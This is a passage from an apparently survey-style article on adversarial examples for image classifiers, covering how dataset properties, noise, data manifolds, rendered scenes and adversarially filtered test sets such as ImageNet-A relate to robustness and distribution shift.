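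Rounding explains part of this. If every value is 0 or 1, a classifier can round its input first, which undoes any change smaller than 0.5. Rounding also works at p = 16, because saturation has moved every value far enough from 0.5 that a change of 8/255 can't push it across. Networks trained on fully saturated images score about 80%, so a network that used only the rounded values would too, and the robust accuracy at p = 16 is almost exactly that.

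The result at p = 4 is harder to explain. The attack can push only the two middle values out of 256 across the midpoint, and those barely cross it. Rounding would therefore protect nearly every colour value, but robust accuracy was 64%. Adversarial training may have missed a more robust classifier, in which case the experiment partly measures how the training method responds to the data.

### Exposure, edges and image size

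Smoothing and saturation are artificial, so Ding and colleagues also tested gamma correction, which cameras and photo software apply all the time. It replaces each pixel value x with x^γ, which brightens a picture when γ is below 1 and darkens it when γ is above 1. On CIFAR-10, as γ ranged from 0.6 to 1.4, clean accuracy stayed almost the same with ordinary training, but both clean and robust accuracy varied widely with adversarial training. The same defence could therefore score quite differently on two collections of the same objects photographed at different exposures.

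The other test compared Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, with a copy that kept only the outlines found by an edge detector. The outlines contain less information and were harder to classify, so clean accuracy under ordinary training fell from 92.7% to 88.3%. They were also easier to defend, and robust accuracy rose from 65.3% to 86.6%.

Image size also affects robustness, but the effect depends on the defence and the attack. In *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning*, Pan and Zufelt (2020) retrained ordinary networks on enlarged and reduced copies of standard datasets. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, networks without a defence almost always resisted L∞ attacks better when the images were smaller. When the researchers compressed images before classifying them as a defence, the networks often resisted attacks better on larger images, perhaps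 because compression destroys more of the useful information in small ones. Under these compression defences, DeepFool, an attack that looks for the nearest point where the classification changes, was about equally effective at all sizes.

### Two explanations that fell short

Ding and colleagues tested two possible causes of the differences, one of which was how much room an attacker has to perturb an image. Because pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, an attacker can make a grey pixel lighter or darker but can only make a black pixel lighter. If every value is 0 or 1, each can move in only one direction, which halves its usual range. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, this shrinks the region open to the attacker by a factor of 2³⁰⁷².

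Letting PGD use pixel values below 0 and above 1 gives the attacker the same room on every version of the data. If saturated images were more robust because they left the attacker less room, this change should have removed their advantage. Robust accuracy stayed at 79.4% for p = 16 and fell from 79.7% to 79.4% for fully saturated images. The largest drop was for rounded digits, from 98.1% to 96.1%. The extra room hardly helped because attacks succeed by moving in particular directions, and most of the added volume lies in other directions.

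The other candidate explanation was the distance between classes. Saturation pushes images apart, and a classifier should be easier to defend when the classes are farther apart. Ding and colleagues measured the Euclidean distance from images near the edge of each class to their nearest neighbours in other classes. This distance rose and fell with robust accuracy across most versions of the data.

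They then reduced the contrast of the original and rounded digits until their distance between classes matched that of the smoothed digits, 6.85. Robust accuracy was 89.6% for the smoothed digits, 94.9% for the original digits and 98.5% for the rounded ones, so distance between classes can't explain the gap of about nine points between the smoothed and rounded digits.

Rounding explains the highest of these figures. The shrunken digits still have only two pixel values, about 0.1 and 0.9, and a change of 0.3 cannot move a pixel past the midpoint between them. Gaps in the range of pixel values may therefore matter more than average distances between images. Ding and colleagues attribute the robustness of the edge images to their two-valued pixels but give no general explanation.

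Their results also point to a shortage of data. On the original CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network withstood attacks on 90.3% of its training images but only 43.2% of test images. A wider network did not improve the test result, but a larger training set did, and the result was still improving when all the available data had been used. The amount of data needed depends on the distribution. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of 77 papers, describes a proof by Schmidt and colleagues for data in which each class has a Gaussian distribution. A linear classifier needs a fixed number of examples to be accurate on such data, but to be equally accurate under attack, it needs a number that grows with the square root of the dimension. For data made of two-valued pixels, this difference disappears if the classifier can be nonlinear.

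Ilyas and colleagues changed only the training images. They used a robust ResNet-50 to rebuild each image so that it mainly contained the patterns this network relied on. Networks trained in the ordinary way on the rebuilt images resisted attacks on unaltered photographs. *Understanding (Non-)Robust Feature Disentanglement* (2020) repeated the test and found that the gain in robustness held for several versions of PGD and for other network designs. Clean accuracy stayed within about 4 points of its usual level when 10% of each training batch was original images, but fell greatly when none were. These results support the idea that changing the input distribution can make a model more robust without adversarially training that model.

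### Without the norm ball

Every attack described so far in these experiments had a norm bound, which limits what the experiments show about unrestricted attacks. Gamma correction and finite levels of saturation are reversible, so a new classifier can undo them and then apply the original classifier. As long as people give an image and its altered copy the same label, the new classifier's unrestricted adversarial examples are the altered copies of the original classifier's.

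A reversible alteration cannot change the best possible robustness to unrestricted attacks. It can change robustness to norm-bounded attacks, because the norm ball stays the same size while the images change. At saturation level p = 16, darkening a white pixel by 8/255 in the saturated image corresponds to a change of 0.20 in the original photograph, while the same step on a pixel that was originally at 0.51 corresponds to a change of only 0.006. Saturating the images therefore has the same effect as keeping the original photographs and changing the shape of the region the attacker can search.

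The alteration could still affect which classifier a network learns, and therefore how many unrestricted adversarial examples there are. Ding and colleagues' results make this plausible, but their experiments didn't test it.

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested retraining against an attack with no norm bound. They laid semi-transparent coloured patterns of geometric shapes over ImageNet photographs and fine-tuned three ResNet-50 networks, with a pattern on half of the training images. The networks became more robust to patterns with a new structure, but not to patterns in new colours.

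The patterns do not depend on the model, so a defender can sample them. The covariate shift explanation predicts this result if the colours, more than the shapes, determine whether a pattern is unfamiliar to the network. The labels also seem sound. Six people identified more than 93% of the covered images even at the highest opacity, although they chose among only ten quite different classes.

### Noise and the distance to the nearest error

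The remaining experiments with a fixed model change only the test images. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), Ford, Gilmer and colleagues added random noise to photographs and studied how the resulting errors relate to norm-bounded attacks.

The relation is exact if the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat. Suppose the boundary lies at Euclidean distance d from an image x₀.

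1. Add independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value.
2. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across. In any single direction, this part is a normal variable with standard deviation σ, however many pixels there are.
3. The classifier is wrong when this part exceeds d. Its error rate under noise is therefore μ = Φ(−d/σ), with Φ defined as before.
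4. Solving for the distance gives d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ).

For σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33 and the boundary is 0.23 away. The noise is much longer, because every value in the image adds to its length. Its typical length is σ√n, which is 5.5 for a CIFAR-10 image and about 39 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. If the classifier gets one noisy photograph in a hundred wrong, an attacker who knows the right direction needs a change less than a hundredth as long as typical noise.

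The formula assumes a flat decision boundary, which neural networks don't have, so Ford and colleagues compared it with measurements on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level that gave a 1% error rate and used PGD to look for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to the error PGD found was close to the prediction. In one example, a network mistook 0.1% of noisy versions of a panda photograph for a miniature poodle at σ = 0.08. The formula predicts that the nearest image classified as a poodle is at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189.

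However, when the attack could aim for any wrong class, it found an error at a distance of only 0.024. The formula can therefore match the distance to one wrong class even when an error in another class is much closer. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network also didn't fit the formula, because its errors were farther away than predicted. PGD may miss the closest error, so these measured distances can be too large.

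*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) reviews evidence on why a flat boundary is such a good approximation. Near a typical image, the classifier behaves almost linearly in most random directions and curves strongly in only a few, which tend to be the ones that attacks exploit. Adversarial training makes the boundary flatter overall and moves it farther from the images.

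The formula also gives a limit for noisy images that holds for a boundary of any shape, because the inequality for normal distributions that bounds the distance between random latent codes and errors applies to them too. If the error rate under noise is μ, at least half of the noisy images lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. Ford and colleagues found that five networks were close to this limit, so moving their errors much farther from noisy images would require lowering the error rate under noise.

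These results connect norm-bounded attacks to a covariate shift that no attacker designed. A noisy photograph that people still recognise but a network misclassifies is an unrestricted adversarial example, found without any search. Training helps if the shift is known in advance. Training with noise raised an ImageNet network's accuracy on noisy photographs from 40.3% to 67.5%, averaged over five levels of severity. The relation shows only that the errors in noise and the errors near a clean photograph often belong to the same region, not that unfamiliarity causes the errors near the photograph.

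Robustness to one shift also carries over poorly to some others. On images with heavily reduced contrast, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network scored 55.3%, compared with 85.7% for an ordinary network. Training with noise and adversarial training both made networks less accurate under severe fog and contrast changes. On MNIST, adversarial training improved robustness to small perturbations but not accuracy in noise, because the trained network is far from linear. Even an unintended change to the images can greatly reduce accuracy. The noise-trained ImageNet network classified 57% of the noisiest images correctly before compression but only 10% of the published JPEG versions, which look almost the same.

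### Cues that vanish at test time

Testing a network on noisy images can show that it fails under shift, but not what it has learned to rely on. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) addresses this by adding a known cue to MNIST images to create shiftMNIST. In one version, each training image has a single extra pixel at the left edge whose position gives away the digit, and the test images lack this pixel. In the other, each digit class has its own type of background texture during training, and the test images pair digits and textures at random.

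The table gives error rates in percent. A ResNet is a standard network design, and the invertible network keeps all the information in its input.

| Network | Pixel cue, training | Pixel cue removed | Texture cue, training | Textures shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 0.0 | 73.8 | 0.0 | 87.8 |
| Invertible, usual loss | 0.0 | 57.1 | 0.2 | 73.7 |
| Invertible, new loss | 0.02 | 34.7 | 0.5 | 60.0 |

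Random guessing among ten digits would be wrong 90% of the time, so the ResNet had learned little about the digits in the texture version. It was right about its training data, where classifying by digit and classifying by texture give the same labels. The two rules give different labels only on images outside the support of the training distribution, such as a 3 on the texture that belonged to 7s.

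Of these experiments, the one by Jacobsen and colleagues is the clearest case of failure under covariate shift. The labels are still valid, no one searched for inputs the network gets wrong, and the error rises from zero to near chance level. But Jacobsen and colleagues designed the data to cause this failure. Their experiment shows that covariate shift can cause such failures, but not that it causes the ones generative attacks find.

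The paper connects the result to unrestricted attacks through invariance, where the network's answer stays the same even though the true label has changed. For example, an attacker can turn a 3 into an 8 that the network still calls a 3. Attacks usually do the opposite, changing the network's answer but not the true label. Without a norm bound, both procedures can produce the same picture, since an 8 that the network calls a 3 is an error whatever image it came from.

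An invertible network makes it easy to change an image without changing its class scores. The network turns each image into a score for each class and many other numbers that don't affect the classification. Jacobsen and colleagues combined the class scores from one image with the other numbers from a second image and ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second image but received exactly the first image's scores. They did this with digits and ImageNet photographs, and a gradient-based search had a similar effect on a ResNet-152.

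They blame the usual training loss, which doesn't push a network to use more evidence once it has enough to predict the label. Their new loss adds a second classifier that predicts the class from the unused numbers, and trains the network to make that classifier fail. This pushes all evidence about the class into the scores. The new loss cut the invertible network's error from 57.1% to 34.7% on images without the pixel, but the network still misclassified well over half of the images with shuffled textures.

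### Adversarial training when a cue is unreliable

Real cues usually predict the label less reliably than planted ones. In a standard example, most photographs of water birds show water in the background, but some do not. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi reported in 2022 that adversarial training can make a model rely more on such cues, so that it gains protection against norm-bounded attacks but loses robustness to distribution shift. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, worked out when this trade-off should occur.

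In their model, an input has two features, a core feature and a cue. The core feature always matches the label. The cue matches the label with probability ζ (for instance, 95%) in the training data and half of the time in the test data. Each feature follows a normal distribution whose centre depends on the feature's sign. A feature's *separability* is the distance between its two centres relative to the spread.

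As a simpler substitute for adversarial training, they fitted a linear classifier, moved every training example a small step against it, and fitted a second classifier to the moved examples. They then compared the two classifiers' accuracy on unperturbed test data in which the cue was useless.

When the cue was strongly correlated with the label and easier to separate than the core feature, both L2 and L∞ perturbations could make the second classifier worse, as the earlier work suggested. But L∞ perturbations improved it when the correlation was moderate, over a wide range of separabilities, and when the correlation was strong but the core feature was easier to separate than the cue. L2 perturbations did not consistently improve it.

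The norm affects how a perturbation changes a classifier's reliance on the cue. For a rough calculation, suppose a linear classifier weights each feature by its average value in the positive class, with illustrative averages of 2 for the core feature and 1 for the cue. An L∞ perturbation moves both features by the same amount. Lowering each by 0.5 leaves 1.5 and 0.5, so the cue's weight falls from half of the core feature's to a third. If the averages start at 1 for the core feature and 1.8 for the cue, the same perturbation leaves 0.5 and 1.3, so the cue's weight rises from 1.8 times the core feature's to 2.6 times. An L2 perturbation moves each feature in proportion to its weight, which leaves the ratio of the weights unchanged.

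Wang, Pan and Wang confirmed the pattern in simulations, including some that used ordinary adversarial training with new perturbations at every step. All their experiments used linear classifiers and artificial data with two features, not photographs, for which no one has a good way to measure how separable a cue is. The theory is at least consistent with the mixed results of Ford and colleagues, whose adversarially trained network handled noise and blur better than an ordinary one but did much worse at low contrast.

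## Whether adversarial inputs lie inside the training distribution

If classifiers fail on attack images because those images lie outside the training distribution, a search confined to that distribution should find few errors. Testing this requires knowing the distribution, which nobody does for photographs. Researchers have therefore used artificial images drawn from a distribution they define, or approximated the distribution of real data.

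Most papers on this question frame it in terms of a *data manifold*. A 28-by-28-pixel image has 784 values, but if someone makes it by shifting, stretching and rotating a letter, a few numbers determine all 784. The images that such a process can produce form a thin, curved surface in the space of all pixel grids. This surface is the support of the distribution, so any image off it is outside the support.

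### Ordinary attacks step off the manifold

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) built a dataset from the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces. A program randomly shifts, shears, scales and rotates each letter, with six numbers describing the change, and the images it can produce form the data manifold. The researchers ran a norm-bounded attack with an L∞ bound of 0.3, then searched the manifold for the point nearest to each attack image, keeping the letter and typeface fixed. The nearest point was almost always the original test image, so the attack had moved the image away from the manifold at nearly a right angle. On EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, they approximated the manifold around an image by the flat space through its 50 nearest neighbours and got the same result.

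The right angle between an attack's perturbation and the manifold can't by itself explain why attacks succeed, because random noise leaves the manifold just as surely. On average, less than 1% of the squared length of a random change in 784 dimensions falls along any given six of them.

A second attack gives better evidence because it changed the six numbers instead of the pixels, so every image stayed on the manifold. For real datasets, Stutz and colleagues trained a generative model on each class and searched its latent codes, much as Song and colleagues searched a GAN. They limited how far the code could move but set no limit on pixel changes. Errors were much harder to find this way.

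They then varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000. With more images, both test error and the success rate of the on-manifold attack fell. The success rate of the ordinary attack barely changed, except for classifiers with adversarial training. Thus only errors on the manifold behaved like ordinary test errors. The covariate shift explanation predicts this result for norm-bounded attacks, if training data determine a classifier's outputs on the manifold but not off it.

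A linear classifier shows how training can leave outputs undetermined for inputs outside the training distribution. Suppose the score is wᵀx and one corner pixel is black, with value 0, in every training image. Each training step adds a multiple of some training images to w, so the weight on that pixel keeps its random starting value. That weight doesn't affect the score of any image from the training distribution, but an attacker can exploit it by changing the pixel. According to *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024), two theoretical studies, by Haldar and colleagues and by Melamed and colleagues, link vulnerability to the number of input dimensions that the data leave unused.

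### Curves with computed labels

A learned generative model may produce images that lie off the true manifold or have the wrong label. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, avoided both problems. Each of their images shows a curve on a 60-by-60-pixel grid, and the task is to decide whether the curve crosses itself. A latent code of 1,200 numbers determines the curve, and a program computes the correct label for any code. A ResNet-34 trained on 66 million of these images, each used once, classified 98.75% of test images correctly.

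An attack on the pixels with a Euclidean norm bound of 0.15, which made the changes very hard to see, cut accuracy to 12.86%. A search over latent codes cut accuracy only to 94.8% at the most effective of nine search radii. The latent search is close to an unrestricted attack, since it doesn't limit the change in pixels, and its oracle is always correct.

The 94.8% figure may be too high. The search raises the loss on the *original* label, so it often pushes a curve across the true class boundary, where the network's new answer is correct. A search that kept the true label fixed might find more errors.

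The two attacks also found different kinds of error. Kindermans and Staats estimated how far each code had to move before the true label changed. Only 6% of ordinary test images were within the smallest distance they tried, compared with 53% of misclassified test images. These misclassified curves tend to be hard for people too, which explains the word "excusable" in the paper's title. Errors from the latent search also tended to lie near the true boundary, while errors from the pixel attack lay at any distance from it, and many showed a curve with an obvious crossing.

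Kindermans and Staats then added random noise to the training images and repeated the pixel attack. Accuracy under attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%, and the remaining errors were again mostly on hard curves. They interpret the noise as inflating the manifold until it includes the attack images. The noise does extend the support of the training distribution to include those images, but its typical length was 4.8, 32 times the attack's bound. Hardly any training image would have been as close to a clean curve as the attack images were, so the network must have learned to give steady answers across the whole neighbourhood of a curve.

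The defence was also weaker on larger images. At 120 by 120 pixels, with the bound doubled to keep the change per pixel the same, accuracy under attack was 88.52%. Kindermans and Staats expect that classifiers trained on a larger and cleaner version of ImageNet would still be open to attack.

### The region a network labels with confidence

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli studied, for each class, the set of all images to which a network gives that class a probability above 90%. They call this set a perceptual manifold, though it need not be a thin surface.

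1. Start from an image of uniform random noise.
2. Change the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the log-probability of the class.
3. Move any pixel value outside the range from 0 to 1 back to the nearest end.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the probability passes 90%.

They measured the dimension of the samples in two ways. The *participation ratio* uses the variances λ of the samples along their principal directions:

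PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, PR is k. The second measure compares the distances from each sample to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the second distance is more than μ times the first with probability μ^(−d), so the two distances become more alike as d grows. With a limited sample, this measure gives only a lower bound on the dimension of a high-dimensional set.

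The table gives both measures for CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 pixel values.

| Set of images | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Confident region, ordinary network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Confident region, most robust networks | about 250 | about 150 |

An ordinary ImageNet network gave a participation ratio above 130,000, where the maximum is 150,528, the number of pixel values in an image. CLIP gave similar results, even when the text was a meaningless string of letters. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that the regions where a model is confident of each class fill so much of image space that any photograph is close to all of them, which would explain why norm-bounded attacks succeed.

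In a test of this idea on 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had confident regions that were lower in dimension and farther from random noise. Most samples still looked like noise, but for the most robust networks, the classes with the lowest dimensions yielded some recognisable horses, dogs and deer.

The figure of 3,060 depends heavily on where the sampling starts. Uniform noise varies equally in all 3,072 directions, and a million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063. An ordinary network becomes confident after only a small change to the noise, so its samples are still almost pure noise. The measurement does show that nearly every noise image is close to one that the network classifies confidently, but starting from plain grey images, for instance, might give a much lower dimension. The two findings about robustness are also less independent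 than they look. If a network's confident region is farther from noise, the sampling has to change the noise more, which would tend to lower the participation ratio.

These results are also hard to apply to unrestricted adversarial examples, which must be images that people can label. Static that a network classifies as a cat doesn't qualify. Real photographs represent the training distribution in these results, but people can also label many other images, including drawings and noisy copies. Networks therefore give confident answers far outside the training distribution, but the dimensions don't measure how many of those answers are errors on images that people recognise.

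Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, started from real images instead. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they found the closest point at which the classification changed, then repeated the search at right angles to the directions already found, until they had 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly from one direction to the next, and the boundary usually stayed close in the directions between them as well. For an ordinary network, even the change in the fiftieth direction was hard to see. Errors near a typical photograph therefore fill a broad region rather than isolated points. This supports the idea behind the dimension measurements without starting from noise, but it covers only 50 of 3,072 dimensions and only small perturbations.

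### Approximate manifolds for photographs

On real images, the results depend on how researchers approximate the manifold. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) approximates the manifold near each image with a flat surface and confines PGD either to that surface or to the directions that leave it. Compared with unconstrained attacks, attacks that left the surface needed a change only 1% to 3% larger, while attacks along the surface needed a change 3.6 times as large on MNIST, 6.2 times on CIFAR-10 and 5.7 times on ImageNet.

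Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They reported that searching the latent codes of generative models fooled networks more often than PGD did. For ordinary networks, the difference was small, and PGD did slightly better on ImageNet. PGD cut accuracy to 5.4% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet, and the latent search cut it to 3.4% and 0.3%. The difference was large for adversarially trained networks, which had 50.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 38.9% on ImageNet under PGD but only 8.5% and 7.2% under the latent search.

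The second comparison mainly confirms that a defence against small pixel changes doesn't cover larger ones, since the latent search has no pixel bound. To keep the labels correct, Xiao and colleagues relied on generators that take the class as an input. Some images may still have changed class or left the true manifold.

They also tested a norm-bounded version on CIFAR-10. The attack cut an ordinary network's accuracy to 12% when restricted to the 500 directions in which training images vary most, and to 22% when restricted to the 500 in which they vary least. But the 500 high-variance directions span a flat space far larger than the set of natural photographs, and adding a pattern from that space to a photograph does not generally produce another natural photograph. The experiment therefore shows that attacks can exploit common directions of variation, but not that they stay on the manifold.

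Other measurements use a network's internal features instead of the image's pixels. *GeoDetect* (2026) found that attacks on a version of CLIP moved its image embeddings into directions that are rare for clean images. Collins and colleagues plotted the features of unrestricted adversarial images they had made with a diffusion model. These images formed clusters between real photographs of the true class and those of the target class. They seem unusual for either class, but their position could also mean that they are ambiguous.

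### Errors in rendered scenes

The main evidence on the other side comes from Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*. They rendered about half a million training images from 3D models of objects in 11 categories. All objects had the same plain material and the same background, so neither could indicate the category. Ten numbers set the camera's position, aim, orientation and field of view, and eleven more set each of the one to four lights. They drew these settings from fixed distributions, mostly uniform, so new draws give test images from exactly the training distribution. The 3D model supplies the correct label for each image.

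Their method, CMA-Search, looks for errors near an image that the network gets right.

1. Start from the camera or light settings of that image.
2. Draw a group of slightly different settings from a normal distribution and render an image for each.
3. Stop if the network misclassifies one of the images.
4. Otherwise, take the settings that gave the correct category the lowest probability, and shift and reshape the normal distribution to favour settings like them.
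5. Repeat from step 2, for at most 15 rounds.

The search needs no gradients, so it works even with only three settings to adjust. It keeps the settings within the range used for training but doesn't limit how much the pixels change.

The table gives accuracy on random test images, the share of correctly classified images for which the search found an error, and the average change in settings as a share of their range. All figures are percentages. The last three networks are transformers.

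| Network | Accuracy | Errors found, camera | Camera change | Errors found, light | Light change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 75 | 71 | 1.83 | 42 | 6.52 |
| ResNet18, pretrained | 76 | 58 | 1.79 | 36 | 5.36 |
| Anti-aliased network | 82 | 45 | 2.32 | 40 | 7.03 |
| Truly shift-invariant network | 80 | 53 | 2.22 | 25 | 6.72 |
| ViT | 58 | 85 | 1.34 | 65 | 4.63 |
| DeiT | 63 | 85 | 1.27 | 51 | 4.54 |
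| DeiT, distilled | 64 | 86 | 1.22 | 55 | 4.49 |

Madan and colleagues argue that these errors cast doubt on theories that attribute such failures to systematic differences between training and test distributions. They prefer an explanation based on concentration of measure. In this account, most data in high dimensions lie close to the true boundary between classes, so a slightly misplaced learned boundary leaves errors near most inputs.

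The accuracy column weakens the argument. The ResNet18 misclassified a quarter of random test images, and the transformers misclassified 36% to 42%. The less accurate networks also had more errors near images they classified correctly. Madan and colleagues plotted the camera settings of misclassified images and found no clear pattern, so the errors are scattered across the whole range. When errors are common and scattered, a short search will often find one.

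The average camera change was only 1.83%, which means that correctly and incorrectly classified views lie close together. If a network were wrong on 25% of images because it failed on one block of difficult views, such as objects seen from below, most correctly classified images would be far from an error. Testing random camera moves of the same size would show how much of the effect comes from the search.

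It is also unclear how many of these errors count as unrestricted adversarial examples. The labels are correct by construction, but some views may be too dark, distant or oddly angled for people to recognise the object. The images also do not directly test the preferred explanation, because the true boundary between two kinds of object is hard to define, as Madan and colleagues acknowledge.

They also applied the search to ImageNet photographs, using a network that creates slightly shifted views of a single picture. The search found errors by both a ResNet18 and CLIP. They describe these views as only approximately inside the training distribution.

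### Two boxes of points

In Madan and colleagues' synthetic task, each input is a list of numbers, all between −10 and 10 for one class and all between 20 and 40 for the other. Unless the training set was very large, their search found a misclassified input from nearly every starting point, with all its numbers still within the range for the correct class. Poor accuracy can't explain this, because nearly all the networks they attacked were over 99% accurate. Going from 20 to 100 dimensions raised the amount of data needed for robustness almost a hundredfold. In 500 dimensions, even 10 million training points were not enough.

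A network can be this accurate and still make errors inside the box. In 100 dimensions, the average of the 100 numbers is close to 0 for random points from the first class, with a standard deviation of 0.58. Suppose a network outputs "second class" whenever the average exceeds 5. It would misclassify a random point from the first class only if the average were almost nine standard deviations above its mean, so no feasible test on random points would reveal an error. But a search can find misclassified points inside the first box, such as the one where every number is 8.

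This picture fits their observations that the errors form a continuous region near the boundary between the classes and get farther from the starting points as the training set grows.

Madan and colleagues added 20,000 errors found by the search to 100,000 training points in the 100-dimensional task and retrained the network. The search still succeeded every time. They say this was to be expected, because errors from inside the training distribution only make the training set slightly larger. That seems wrong, because a network with 99% accuracy would misclassify only about 200 of 20,000 random points, so a set of 20,000 errors is very different from an ordinary sample. More likely, the other box can be approached from many directions, and retraining corrected only some of them. Dunn and colleagues found something similar with retuned GANs. The result is also weak evidence about adversarial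 training, which is stronger than a single round of retraining because it creates new attack inputs throughout.

Another of their experiments is harder to explain by the input distribution alone. They retrained one robust network for the 20-dimensional task several times, changing one thing at a time. The search succeeded from 8% of starting points on average when they drew new training data, but from 99% when they kept the data and changed the random initial weights. The same training points could therefore produce either a robust network or a fragile one.

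### Support and weight

The dispute is partly about what counts as a shift. Covariate shift is any change in p(x) without a change in how inputs are labelled, and a search for adversarial inputs changes p(x) even if it stays within the support of the training distribution. For example, a search that returned only the ResNet18's errors, in their usual proportions, would make each of them four times as common. Madan and colleagues refuted the stronger claim that adversarial inputs always lie outside the support, as the experiment with points on two spheres had already done.

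This reply justifies the term "shift", but shift explains the errors only if the classifier fails because it had little or no training data like the adversarial inputs. The evidence for this depends on how much probability the training distribution assigns to the region where the errors lie.

In the rendered scenes, that probability is between 18% and 42%. The training set contained many similar images, so the errors show that the networks haven't learned the task well. In the two-box task, the probability is below 1% and may be almost zero. A shortage of training data in the relevant regions is a plausible cause, especially since very large training sets helped. For the pixel attacks on letters and curves, the probability is essentially zero when the training images have no added noise. For the curves, either confining the search to the manifold or adding noise to the training images eliminated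 more than 90% of the errors.

Distribution shift may therefore still explain most norm-bounded errors on ordinary networks when the data are plentiful and the manifold is known. But keeping inputs inside the training distribution doesn't guarantee that a classifier is safe. The results of Madan and colleagues suggest that a network can fail on images its own training process could have produced, a small camera movement away from images it gets right. This doesn't show that ordinary attacks work the same way, because those attacks do leave the distribution.

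Neither position settles the case of generative attacks on photographs, because nobody can calculate how much probability the training distribution gives to an image from a GAN or a diffusion model. The errors these attacks find could be outside that distribution, or rare or common within it. A rendered dataset could help settle this if networks reached 99% accuracy on it. Researchers could then search for errors inside and outside the training range and compare how many they found in each.

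## Tests of current models on collected and generated hard images

Unlike the makers of the rendered scenes, researchers who test deployed models usually can't define the training distribution. They instead collect or generate images that some model gets wrong and count how often other models fail on them. None of the tests in this section has a norm bound, so checking the labels matters as much as the scores.

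### Filtering ordinary photographs

In adversarial filtering, researchers gather many unmodified images, delete those that a chosen model gets right, and test other models on the rest. This turns the test set attack into a dataset. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) was the first paper to collect images this way, and it built ImageNet-A in four steps.

1. Download photographs of 200 ImageNet classes from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr, where users have labelled or tagged them.
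2. Show ten crops of each photograph to two ResNet-50 networks. Delete it if either network gets any crop right or gives the correct class a probability above 15%.
3. Keep at most 15 photographs of any one confusion, such as a Persian cat labelled as a lynx.
4. Look through the remaining photographs and keep clear ones that show a single class.

For dragonflies, the first step produced 81,413 photographs, the second left 8,925, and the third left 1,452, from which the researchers picked 80. The full set has 7,500 images. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that the graduate students who built it could classify about 90% of them.

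The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-A in percent. Ordinary classifiers usually score at least 90% on standard ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes.

| Network | Year | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2019 paper | 2.2 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 2019 paper | 1.7 |
| ResNet-50, pre-trained on about 14 million images | 2019 paper | 11.4 |
| DeiT-base, a transformer | 2019 paper | 28.2 |
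| Perception Encoder, base size | 2025 | 62.4 |
| Perception Encoder, large size | 2025 | 89.0 |

*Perception Encoder* (2025) reports the last two scores, and 89.0% is about the same as the estimate for people. These networks classify a picture by matching it to class names, without training on ImageNet's labels. *IronViT* (2026) still used the large one as a standard point of comparison more than a year later.

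Both Perception Encoder networks saw 5.4 billion training examples. If these were the same examples, ImageNet-A was an equally large shift for both, yet the error was 37.6% for one and 11.0% for the other, while their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs differed by only about 5 percentage points. The size of a shift therefore doesn't determine how much it raises the error. The larger network also takes in more detailed images, which may help with small objects.

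Hendrycks and colleagues measured the shift from ImageNet with FID, a distance between sets of images. It was about 50 between ImageNet-A and ImageNet's validation images, and about 1 between ImageNet's own validation and test images. But ImageNet-A's photographs come from different websites than ImageNet's and have also passed through a filter. Without an FID or an error rate for the unfiltered downloads, nobody can tell how much each difference contributed.

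### Whose difficulty a filtered set measures

Filtering is itself a covariate shift, and one that depends on the filtering model, f. If the filter keeps exactly the images that f gets wrong, the error of another model h on them is

(share of original images that both get wrong) / (share that f gets wrong)

Suppose f and h each misclassify 10% of the original images, including 4% that both misclassify. The filtered set contains only the images f misclassifies, so f scores 0% on it and h scores 60%, although the two are equally accurate on the original images. h's score therefore depends on how many of f's errors it shares. The new ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and colleagues trained scored only 2.2% on photographs selected with two other ResNet-50s, so it shared nearly all of their errors.

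The filter also concentrates labelling mistakes, so the final inspection by people is essential. It kept 11% of the dragonfly photographs. If 2% of the downloads had been mislabelled and most of those had passed the filter, nearly a fifth of the remaining pictures would have had the wrong label.

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) measured both effects on language tasks. The study filtered four sets of questions with each of 18 models and tested all 18 on every filtered set. On one task, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. Apart from the weakest models, which had no room to fall, nearly every model dropped several places in the ranking when the filter came from the same pre-trained model, and no model rose. The rest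 of the ranking also changed with the choice of filter.

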